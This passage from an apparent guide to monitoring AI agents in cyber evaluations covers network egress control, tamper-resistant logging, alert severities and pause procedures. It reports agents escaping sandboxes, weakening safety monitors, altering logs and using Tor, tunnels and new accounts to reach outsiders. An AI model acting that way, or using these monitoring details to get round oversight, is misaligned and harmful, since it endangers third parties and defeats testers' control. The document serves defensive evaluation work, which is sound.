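The second attempt comes from the agent, but it may have been following installation instructions without accounting for the closed network. If the prompt didn't mention that the network was closed, the testers should correct the prompt. If it did, a single attempt may still be a habit, but further attempts by other routes are harder to excuse. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an internal research model that kept trying to reach the internet after its sandbox's proxy failed.

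The fourth attempt could be innocent too, since an agent in a hacking test may mistype an address or scan too wide a range. But a connection to a remote-login port on an unknown machine is serious enough to check while the run is still in progress, and reading the transcript will often show within minutes whether it was innocent.

The program's name is not enough to identify an alert as background traffic, because the agent may have altered the process log or started an update tool itself. Before dismissing the alert, reviewers should check that the destination and timing match those in the trial without an agent.

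### Collecting logs outside the agent's machine

An agent can alter the logs on its own machine deliberately or damage them by accident, for example by deleting them along with other files to free space on a full disk. Logs kept on a single-use machine are also lost when the testers delete the machine.

The evidence therefore has to be sent off the machine as events happen. Slides by AWS (2026) warn that customers often lack records such as prompt logs and traces of agents' decisions, and that evidence not collected before an incident won't be available afterwards. The test machine should be able to send entries to the log store but not read, change or delete them. Keeping the store in a separate cloud account also helps, because credentials found in the test environment won't work there.

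On a closed network, sending logs out of the machine requires a permitted connection. Testers can have the host computer collect the logs, or allow traffic to one internal log server that has no route to the internet. Cloud flow logs don't need such a connection because the provider records them outside the virtual machine, but testers still need the process log to identify which program made a connection.

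### When logs stop arriving

On a closed network, a run with no attempted outside connections looks much like a run with a broken log, because both produce an empty list of refused connections. Testers who assume an empty list means no attempts could miss every attempt in a run. A log most likely breaks because of a failed disk or an expired certificate, but an agent may also be responsible. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its safety monitoring in two cases. The US agencies' guidance lists validating and securing monitors among its ten key practices.

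One remedy is a heartbeat, a short message that the logging program sends at regular intervals even when it has nothing to report. Suppose it sends one every minute and the network loses 1% of them at random. If every missed message raised an alert, a ten-hour run would produce about six false alarms. Alerting only after three missed messages in a row cuts this to about one false alarm in every 1,700 runs, and testers still learn of a failure within about three minutes. Real losses tend to come in bursts, so false alarms would be more frequent than this estimate.

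A heartbeat proves only that the logging program is running. To check the rest of the chain, testers can schedule a connection from the test machine to 192.0.2.1, an address reserved for documentation. The firewall should refuse the connection, and the log entry should reach the alert system within the usual delivery time. If it doesn't, entries for the agent's refused connections might not arrive either.

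Numbering the entries reveals smaller gaps. If the log store receives entries 1,041, 1,042 and 1,045, two are missing. AWS's flow logs have a similar check, a status field that distinguishes periods with no traffic from periods when the service skipped some records. A gap doesn't prove that an agent interfered, but reviewers can't call that part of the run clean until they find the missing entries or check another record.

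### Realism and cost

The main objection to closed networks is Irregular's argument that an offline test may understate what a model can do. *AI Sandbox Escapes at Irregular* (2026), by the security firm Security Arsenal, accepts this reasoning for evaluation. AISI said in August that it had once judged the risk of internet access acceptable, but hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

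The objection applies much more to tests that a model fails. If a model succeeds offline, it clearly has the ability, and internet access would hardly have made the result more worrying. If it fails, testers can't tell whether it lacked the skill or only a tool it could have downloaded. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) includes both outcomes. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, has no deliberately planted way in. The two GPT-6 models solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If these runs were offline, as the October rule requires, the successes are convincing, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failure may partly reflect the lack of internet access.

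Testers can narrow the gap by supplying what the agent would otherwise look for online. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI now does something similar in training, giving its most advanced models a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. A stored copy works well for reading, but an agent can't use it to log in to a real service or message anyone. Testers can build imitation services for these tasks inside the range, although a crude imitation may convince the agent that nothing in the test is real.

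Building all this takes a lot of resources for a small evaluator. AISI needed several teams and help from the National Cyber Security Centre to complete its first phase. It published its changes, hoping they would help others, and offers its sandboxing tools for free. Its sandboxing protocol helps evaluators choose how tightly to restrict an agent's tools, host machine and network access. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to develop common practice with industry and isn't seeking to mandate requirements.

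Even with shared tools, each evaluator still has to copy software packages and repair tests that rely on a live connection. But much of the benefit comes from blocking outbound traffic and logging refused connections, which ordinary sandbox and cloud settings already allow. An open network requires someone to build traffic baselines, run an inspecting proxy and investigate false alarms. For an evaluator with only a few staff, a closed network may well be less work, and internet access can be reserved for the few tests that need it.

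## Setting the severity of each alert

Testers need to set a severity for each alert rule before the first run, and they can start from ratings that security companies and researchers have published. Amazon's GuardDuty, which monitors customers' AWS accounts for signs of attack, has a default severity for every alert it can raise.

### Published ratings

GuardDuty scores each alert from 1 to 10 and groups the scores into four levels, which AWS's *Severity levels of GuardDuty findings* defines.

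| Level | Score | Meaning | AWS's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.0–3.9 | A suspicious attempt that didn't compromise the customer's environment | No immediate action |
| Medium | 4.0–6.9 | Suspicious activity that differs from normal behaviour | Investigate as soon as convenient |
| High | 7.0–8.9 | Someone has compromised a machine or login and is using it | Act immediately, for example by shutting the machine down |
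| Critical | 9.0–10.0 | A multi-step attack may be in progress or have just happened | Put it ahead of other work |

AWS's *GuardDuty EC2 finding types* lists default severity ratings for alerts on virtual machines. It rates connections to a Tor entry relay and data sent out through DNS queries as High, and an unusually large amount of traffic to one outside machine as Medium. It has no alert specifically for public tunnelling services or new accounts at outside providers.

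Sigma, an open format for sharing detection rules between security products, has rules for the tunnelling services. Roth's *Process Initiated Network Connection To Ngrok Domain* (2022) and his Linux rule, *Communication To Ngrok Tunneling Service* (2022), rate connections to ngrok as high. *Network Connection Initiated To Cloudflared Tunnels Domains* (Saifullah and Bencherchali, 2024) and *Network Connection Initiated To DevTunnels Domain* (Saifullah) rate connections to Cloudflare's and Microsoft's tunnels as medium. Yugoslavskiy's *DNS Exfiltration and Tunneling Tools Execution* rates programs that tunnel through DNS as high, the same rating as in GuardDuty.

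| Signal | GuardDuty | Sigma rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tor client | High | Not compared |
| Unusual traffic volume | Medium | Not compared |
| Data sent through DNS | High | High |
| ngrok tunnel | No specific alert | High |
| Cloudflare or Microsoft tunnel | No specific alert | Medium |

The three tunnelling services do much the same job, so their ratings probably differ because each author expected a different amount of legitimate use. Roth's first ngrok rule includes a comment that its level depends on the organisation's policy. Testers who forbid public tunnels can give all three services the same rating.

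### Why company ratings may not suit agent tests

GuardDuty rates the risk to the customer's own environment, but in an agent test the machine is disposable and the people most at risk are outsiders. A High rating is meant for a machine that someone has taken over, whereas the testers gave the agent control on purpose. Shutting the machine down, as AWS suggests, would end the run, but staff would still have to find out what the agent had done to other people and whether other runs were doing the same.

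GuardDuty rates password guessing Low if the customer's machine is the target and High if it is the attacker, which is closer to what testers need. But guessing passwords inside the range is part of a hacking test, so the rating also has to depend on where the target is. GuardDuty's port sweep alert already makes this distinction by counting only public addresses.

Some GuardDuty alerts depend on a machine's history. The volume alert, for example, fires when a machine sends more traffic to a particular host than it ever has. A new test machine has no history, so testers need the egress baseline instead. AWS also warns that an alert may lack details of a machine that has already shut down, so testers who delete machines after each run need their own list of which run used which machine.

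### Likelihood, harm and speed

Sublime Security's *Rule Severity* describes severity as "confidence-weighted impact", which combines the chance that an alert is right with the damage the attack could do. This is a sensible way to rank alerts, but two alerts with the same score can differ in urgency. Suppose testers score harm from 1 to 100 and multiply it by the chance that the alert is right. An alert with an 80% chance of being right and a harm score of 5 gets 4 points, and so does one with a 4% chance and a harm score of 100. A reviewer could leave the first until the afternoon, but the second may need attention now if the harm could happen within the hour.

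Testers should therefore consider three questions separately:

- How likely is it that the activity is off scope?
- How much harm could it do to outsiders?
- How fast could it grow?

AISI assessed its agents' off-scope actions by their potential for real-world harm, but how quickly to respond also depends on how fast the harm can happen. The package that Mythos 5 published during Anthropic's tests reached 15 outside machines in less than an hour. A login token in a public post can spread off-scope activity to other runs, as one did at AISI. When an agent uploads private data, most of the damage may be done by the time the transfer ends.

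For some signals, testers can't judge the harm from the alert alone. Tor, for example, hides the traffic's final destination, so a Tor alert could mean anything from a harmless download to an attack on a stranger. Until someone reads the transcript, it is safer to assume the harm could be serious.

### How likely an alert is to be right

Testers can estimate the likelihood with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives:

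P(off scope | alert) = P(alert | off scope) × P(off scope) / [P(alert | off scope) × P(off scope) + P(alert | in scope) × P(in scope)]

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability that a run is off scope given that it raised an alert. P(off scope) is the base rate, the share of all runs that go off scope.

Suppose Tor appears in 10% of off-scope runs and 0.1% of in-scope runs, and the rule detects it every time. In AISI's July test, 10 of 122 runs went off scope. At that rate, 12,200 runs would include 1,000 off-scope runs, and 100 of those would use Tor. About 11 of the 11,200 in-scope runs would also use it. About 90% of the alerts (100 of 111) would therefore be correct.

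If only 1 run in 10,000 went off scope, which is the upper limit Irregular gave for its incidents, a million runs would include 100 off-scope runs. Ten of those would use Tor, as would about 1,000 in-scope runs. The same rule would then be right in only 10 of 1,010 alerts, or about 1% of the time.

The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring how often something occurs when judging evidence for it. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alerts would still be false. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, about 98% of its alerts would be false.

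*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied 115 million network alerts from one security operations centre, a team that monitors an organisation's systems. Only about 0.01% of the centre's daily alerts were linked to a true attack, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to sort alerts that cites the study.

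Axelsson found that reducing false alarms usually helps more than catching a larger share of intrusions. This also holds for the Tor example at the lower base rate. Even if every off-scope run used Tor, alerts would be right only 9% of the time. If testers instead cut the share of in-scope runs that raise the alert from 0.1% to 0.001%, alerts would be right half the time. One way to do this is to turn the alert off for tasks that need Tor.

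The base rate also depends on the model. Mythos 5 went off scope in 9 of 43 runs at AISI, and at that rate a Tor alert would be right about 96% of the time. For a new model, testers may have no base rate to use. Once they find one off-scope run in a batch, they should assume a higher rate for the other runs, because those may share the same faulty prompt or find what the first agent left behind.

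The rates for Tor are also uncertain, because measuring a share as small as 0.1% takes thousands of reference runs. Testers can check whether this matters by trying a less favourable figure. If 1% of in-scope runs used Tor, an alert at AISI's base rate would still be right about 47% of the time, which is more than enough to justify pausing a run.

### When a 1% alert justifies a pause

An alert that is almost always wrong can still be worth acting on if the action costs little. Suppose pausing a run for half an hour costs $25 in computing and staff time. If 1 alert in 100 is right, testers spend $2,500 on pauses for each off-scope run they catch. The pauses are worthwhile if each catch prevents more than $2,500 of harm on average.

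Ndichu and colleagues cite an IBM estimate that the average data breach cost $4.88 million in 2024. If 1 in 1,000 of the off-scope runs would otherwise have led to a breach of that size, catching a run would prevent $4,880 of harm on average. The true chance is unknown, and an average for company breaches may not fit the harm agents cause, but the example shows that catching a run can be worthwhile even when the chance of a breach is small.

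Pauses are much more expensive if they ruin the run. If each false alarm wastes $5,000 of work, and there are 100 false alarms for every off-scope run caught, testers lose $500,000 per catch. They should therefore make pauses easy to reverse before making them automatic.

The harness can pause a run by holding back the agent's next command while a firewall outside the machine blocks the machine's outbound traffic. The firewall also has to cut connections that are already open, because some firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections. Programs that the agent started earlier can then keep running without reaching anyone outside. If the alert is false, staff can restore the earlier firewall rules and let the agent continue. They should stop the test's clock during the pause so the agent doesn't lose time.

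Some runs won't resume properly after a pause, for example because a login on the target expires. Testers can find out how often this happens by pausing a few ordinary runs and trying to resume them.

Companies face a harder choice than testers when responding to alerts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is costly when most are false, but ignoring signals makes detection useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond. Waiting can make sense when a hasty response might lock out a legitimate customer. Testers can pause an agent first and investigate afterwards, because it can usually sit idle for half an hour without inconveniencing anyone.

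### Response times and actions

Four severity levels are enough for most tests. Each has a time limit and an action, so the person on duty doesn't have to decide what "high" means during an incident.

| Level | Response time | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Before anyone uses the run's results | Software records the alert and the run continues |
| Same-day review | Within 12 hours, including weekends | A person reads the relevant part of the transcript while the run continues |
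| Immediate call | Within 30 minutes, at any hour | Software calls the person on duty and pauses the run if nobody responds in time |
| Automatic pause and isolation | Within seconds of the alert | Software pauses the run, cuts the machine off from the internet and other runs, and calls the person on duty |

The 30-minute limit matches OpenAI's new target for notifying staff. Same-day review has to include weekends because agents keep running then, and AISI's off-scope activity began on a Saturday. A team with no weekend reviewers can set the software to pause any run whose alert has not been reviewed after 12 hours.

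Isolation should preserve the machine's disk and memory for investigators. If the alert concerns a relay or proxy that several runs share, the software should isolate that too, because other agents could keep using it.

### Proposed ratings

The table below is this reference's synthesis of the published ratings and the 2026 cases. It isn't an established standard, and testers should adjust it once they have measured their own false alarms. In the table, "tunnel" means any connection tunneled to a machine outside the range, including through DNS.

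| Signal | Open egress | Allowlisted egress | Closed egress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual volume | Same-day review | Same-day review | Automatic pause and isolation |
| First-seen destination | Log | Log if permitted; same-day review if refused | Same-day review if refused |
| Tor | Automatic pause and isolation | Immediate call if refused | Immediate call if refused |
| Tunnel | Automatic pause and isolation | Immediate call if refused | Immediate call if refused |
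| Account registration | Immediate call | Immediate call | Immediate call for an attempt |

Under an allowlisted or closed policy, any connection that reaches a forbidden destination should trigger an automatic pause and isolation, whatever the signal. Such a connection means the network control has failed, and other runs may be able to get out the same way. Calling someone first might be too slow, since in the most aggressive Opus 4.7 run an estimated 7 to 25 minutes passed between the first outside contact and the download of users' email addresses.

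Refused connections get a lower rating because the firewall has prevented the immediate harm. They still need attention, since an agent that fails to reach Tor may try something else. A refused connection to a remote-login port on an unknown machine deserves an immediate call, even though it would otherwise count only as a first-seen destination. Ordinary background software should raise no alert once testers have identified it.

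Tor and tunnel traffic get the highest severity rating on open networks because few tasks need either, and both can hide serious activity. About half of AISI's ten off-scope runs apparently used public tunnelling services, so tunnel traffic may be an even better signal than Tor.

On open networks, an alert for unusual outbound traffic volume gets a same-day review because volume is a poor guide to harm. This matches GuardDuty's Medium rating. A first-seen destination gets only a log entry because ordinary agents often visit new sites. If the agent also sends the new site more than a few kilobytes, the alert should get a same-day review.

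An account registration gets an immediate call so that someone can intervene before the agent uses the account to contact strangers or publish software. Registering the account rarely does much damage by itself. An undeclared key in an outgoing request should get the same rating. Keys and accounts that testers have declared in advance need no alert unless the agent uses them outside their stated purpose.

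### Combined signals

Two weak signals in the same run can justify a stronger response than either would alone. Elastic's *Common rule settings* advises that low-severity alerts can indicate suspicious activity when combined. GuardDuty also uses several signals together to detect attack sequences, such as the compromised cluster of machines listed in AWS's *GuardDuty finding types*. AWS reserves its Critical level for these sequences.

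Bayes' rule can combine signals by multiplying odds. In the Tor example, an off-scope run is 100 times as likely to use Tor as an in-scope one, so a Tor alert multiplies the odds by 100. Suppose an account registration multiplies them by 50. Starting from odds of 1 to 9,999, a run with both signals has odds of 5,000 to 9,999, or about a 33% chance of being off scope, compared with 1% for Tor alone.

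This calculation assumes that the signals are independent within each group of runs, but often they aren't. An agent whose task needs Tor might also have to register an account on a Tor site. If half of the in-scope runs that use Tor also register an account, then a registration after a Tor alert can at most double the odds that the run is off scope. The chance would then be about 2% rather than 33%.

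Testers will rarely have enough data to measure these overlaps, so simple rules are more practical. If separate actions in one run trigger two different signals, the software should respond one level above the more severe signal. A tunnel to a new destination triggers two alerts but counts only once, because both describe the same connection.

In AISI's most serious run, this rule might have helped before the Tor alert. A first-seen file-transfer service would have produced only a log entry on its own. If the upload to that service was also unusually large, the response would have depended on whether the two alerts had separate causes. An account registration alone would have triggered an immediate call, and a separate volume alert would have raised the response to a pause.

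The software should also look for the same signal across different runs. If three runs contact the same unfamiliar repository within an hour, they may all need the same tool, or one agent may have left instructions there for the others. Someone should check all three the same day, even if each alert would normally get only a log entry. A gap in the logs together with any other alert should trigger a pause, because staff cannot rule out activity during the gap.

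### Declared exceptions

Some tasks legitimately produce these signals. GuardDuty lets customers write suppression rules for expected activity, which usually specify the type of alert and the machine involved. For some alerts, AWS suggests identifying the machine by the disk image it started from. That would be a mistake if every machine in a test batch starts from the same image, because an exception for one task would apply to every task in the batch.

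Exceptions for agent tests should specify the signal, the task, the permitted destination and an expiry date. For example, if an agent's task is to investigate a site on Tor, an exception could allow Tor connections until the batch ends on Friday. Tor hides the final destination, so this exception can't limit the agent to that site. Testers could block all other outbound traffic and have someone check the transcript more often to compensate.

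Elastic suggests allowing approved tunnel use based on the program's location or the user account. This works less well if the agent can run the same program under the same account. It is better to allow tunnel use based on an approved destination and a declared tunnel account, though testers may need an inspecting proxy to check the tunnel account.

An exception should reduce an alert to a log entry rather than delete it, so that staff can later see whether an agent used the exception more than expected. Testers should write exceptions before the run, because someone who has just dealt with ten false alarms may be tempted to write one that is too broad. If testers need to add one during a run, a second person should approve it.

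### Alert fatigue and lost runs

Alert fatigue develops when people receive more alerts than they can judge carefully. Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts cope by suppressing whole groups of alerts, skimming by severity and relying too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. These habits leave gaps an attacker could use, and they could also lead testers to miss an agent leaving its test scope.

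Axelsson drew on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people would lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a later experiment by Dutt and colleagues (2012), in which people practised on a set of alarms that were either 52% or 12% real, then judged a set that was 32% real. Those who had practised with more real alarms caught more of the threats and made fewer false accusations.

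Testers can estimate the workload before turning the rules on. The figures below are invented and based on an assumed 1,000 in-scope runs a week on an open network.

| Signal | False alarms a week | Response | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-seen destination | 600 | Log | None during the run |
| Unusual volume | 20 | Same-day review, 15 minutes each | 5 hours |
| Account registration | 5 | Immediate call, 30 minutes each | 2.5 hours |
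| Tor or tunnel | 3 | Automatic pause, 30 minutes each | 1.5 hours |

Reviews take nine hours a week in total, which one person could manage alongside other work. Giving each first-seen destination a 15-minute review as well would add 150 hours a week. Most of these destinations would be harmless, and the reviewer would probably pay less attention to the volume alerts too.

Better rules can reduce the number of alerts without hiding useful ones. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, found that rules create more work for analysts when they don't limit repeated alerts or distinguish successful actions from failed ones. Without such a limit, a program that retries a refused connection every ten seconds would raise 360 alerts an hour. Splunk groups repeated ngrok lookups from the same machine into 15-minute intervals. Testers can similarly group repeated alerts by run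 and destination, as long as a connection that succeeds after failed attempts raises a new alert immediately.

Automatic pauses have a different weakness, which is that a tired reviewer might start releasing runs without reading the transcripts. Before releasing a run, the reviewer should have to record what caused the alert and why that activity was in scope. Testers can also track the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, one of the measures that Ndichu and colleagues use to define alert fatigue.

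Pauses can distort the test's results too. If testers discard every paused run, they may remove the runs in which the agent tried hardest or took the most risks, which could make the model look less capable and better behaved. Testers should resume runs after false alarms and report any they can't resume as a separate group.

Even so, late detection can disrupt far more runs than false alarms do. In the invented example, automatic pauses affect 3 of 1,000 in-scope runs, and most of those can resume. When AISI discovered its incident, it had to end every run still in progress, and it then suspended its highest-risk cyber tests for about two months. For Tor and tunnel traffic, finding the problem earlier justifies a few unnecessary pauses.

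### Testing the rules with planted events

A planted event is harmless activity that testers create to check whether an alert fires and someone responds. AWS's *Understanding and generating Amazon GuardDuty findings* describes two ways to test GuardDuty. Customers can generate sample alerts with made-up details to check whether messages reach the right people. Testing whether GuardDuty detects activity requires the second method, a script that creates real cloud resources and activity.

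Some Sigma rules also have public tests. *Find sigma rule*, an online index, pairs a test that runs ngrok on Windows with rules that should detect it. AWS recommends running its own script in a separate account that isn't used for normal work. Testers should also try their planted events in the real test environment before a batch starts, because a missing log or a different proxy there could make a rule fail even if it works in a separate account.

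The planted events should cover each signal in the severity table and affect only systems that the testers control. A script can upload random data to the testers' server, open a tunnel to that server and fill in a copy of a sign-up page. It can also connect to Tor without visiting any site. The invented timeline below shows one such test on an open network, where the Tor rule relies on flow logs.

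| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:00:00 | The script connects to Tor and keeps sending small amounts of data |
| 22:11:30 | The flow log entry reaches the alert system |
| 22:11:32 | The rule fires and the software orders a pause |
| 22:11:50 | The script's outbound traffic stops |
| 22:24:00 | The person on duty opens the alert |

The pause came 18 seconds after the rule fired, but the traffic continued for nearly 12 minutes because the log arrived late. Testers could shorten this delay by having the firewall check connections against the relay list directly. They would miss the delay if they measured only the time from alert to pause.

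Testers should plant some events at night or on a weekend, without warning the person on duty. A supervisor can keep a private list of them so that nobody reports a drill to an outside provider as a real incident. Testers should also leave these events out of the egress baseline. If Dutt and colleagues' result applies here, regular drills might improve people's judgement by exposing them to threats more often than real ones occur.

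A few successful drills don't prove that a rule is reliable. If it catches all ten planted events, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence. Catching thirty out of thirty would lower that limit to about 10%. The events should vary in timing, size and destination, because repeating the same upload thirty times would test little more than doing it once.

Testers also can't learn from planted events how often off-scope agents use Tor or register accounts. If a rule catches 80% of planted Tor connections and 10% of off-scope runs use Tor, the rule will catch only 8% of off-scope runs. Testers can estimate the false alarm rate by replaying records of known in-scope runs through the rules. They can put this rate and the catch rate into Bayes' rule and change any severity rating the result doesn't support.
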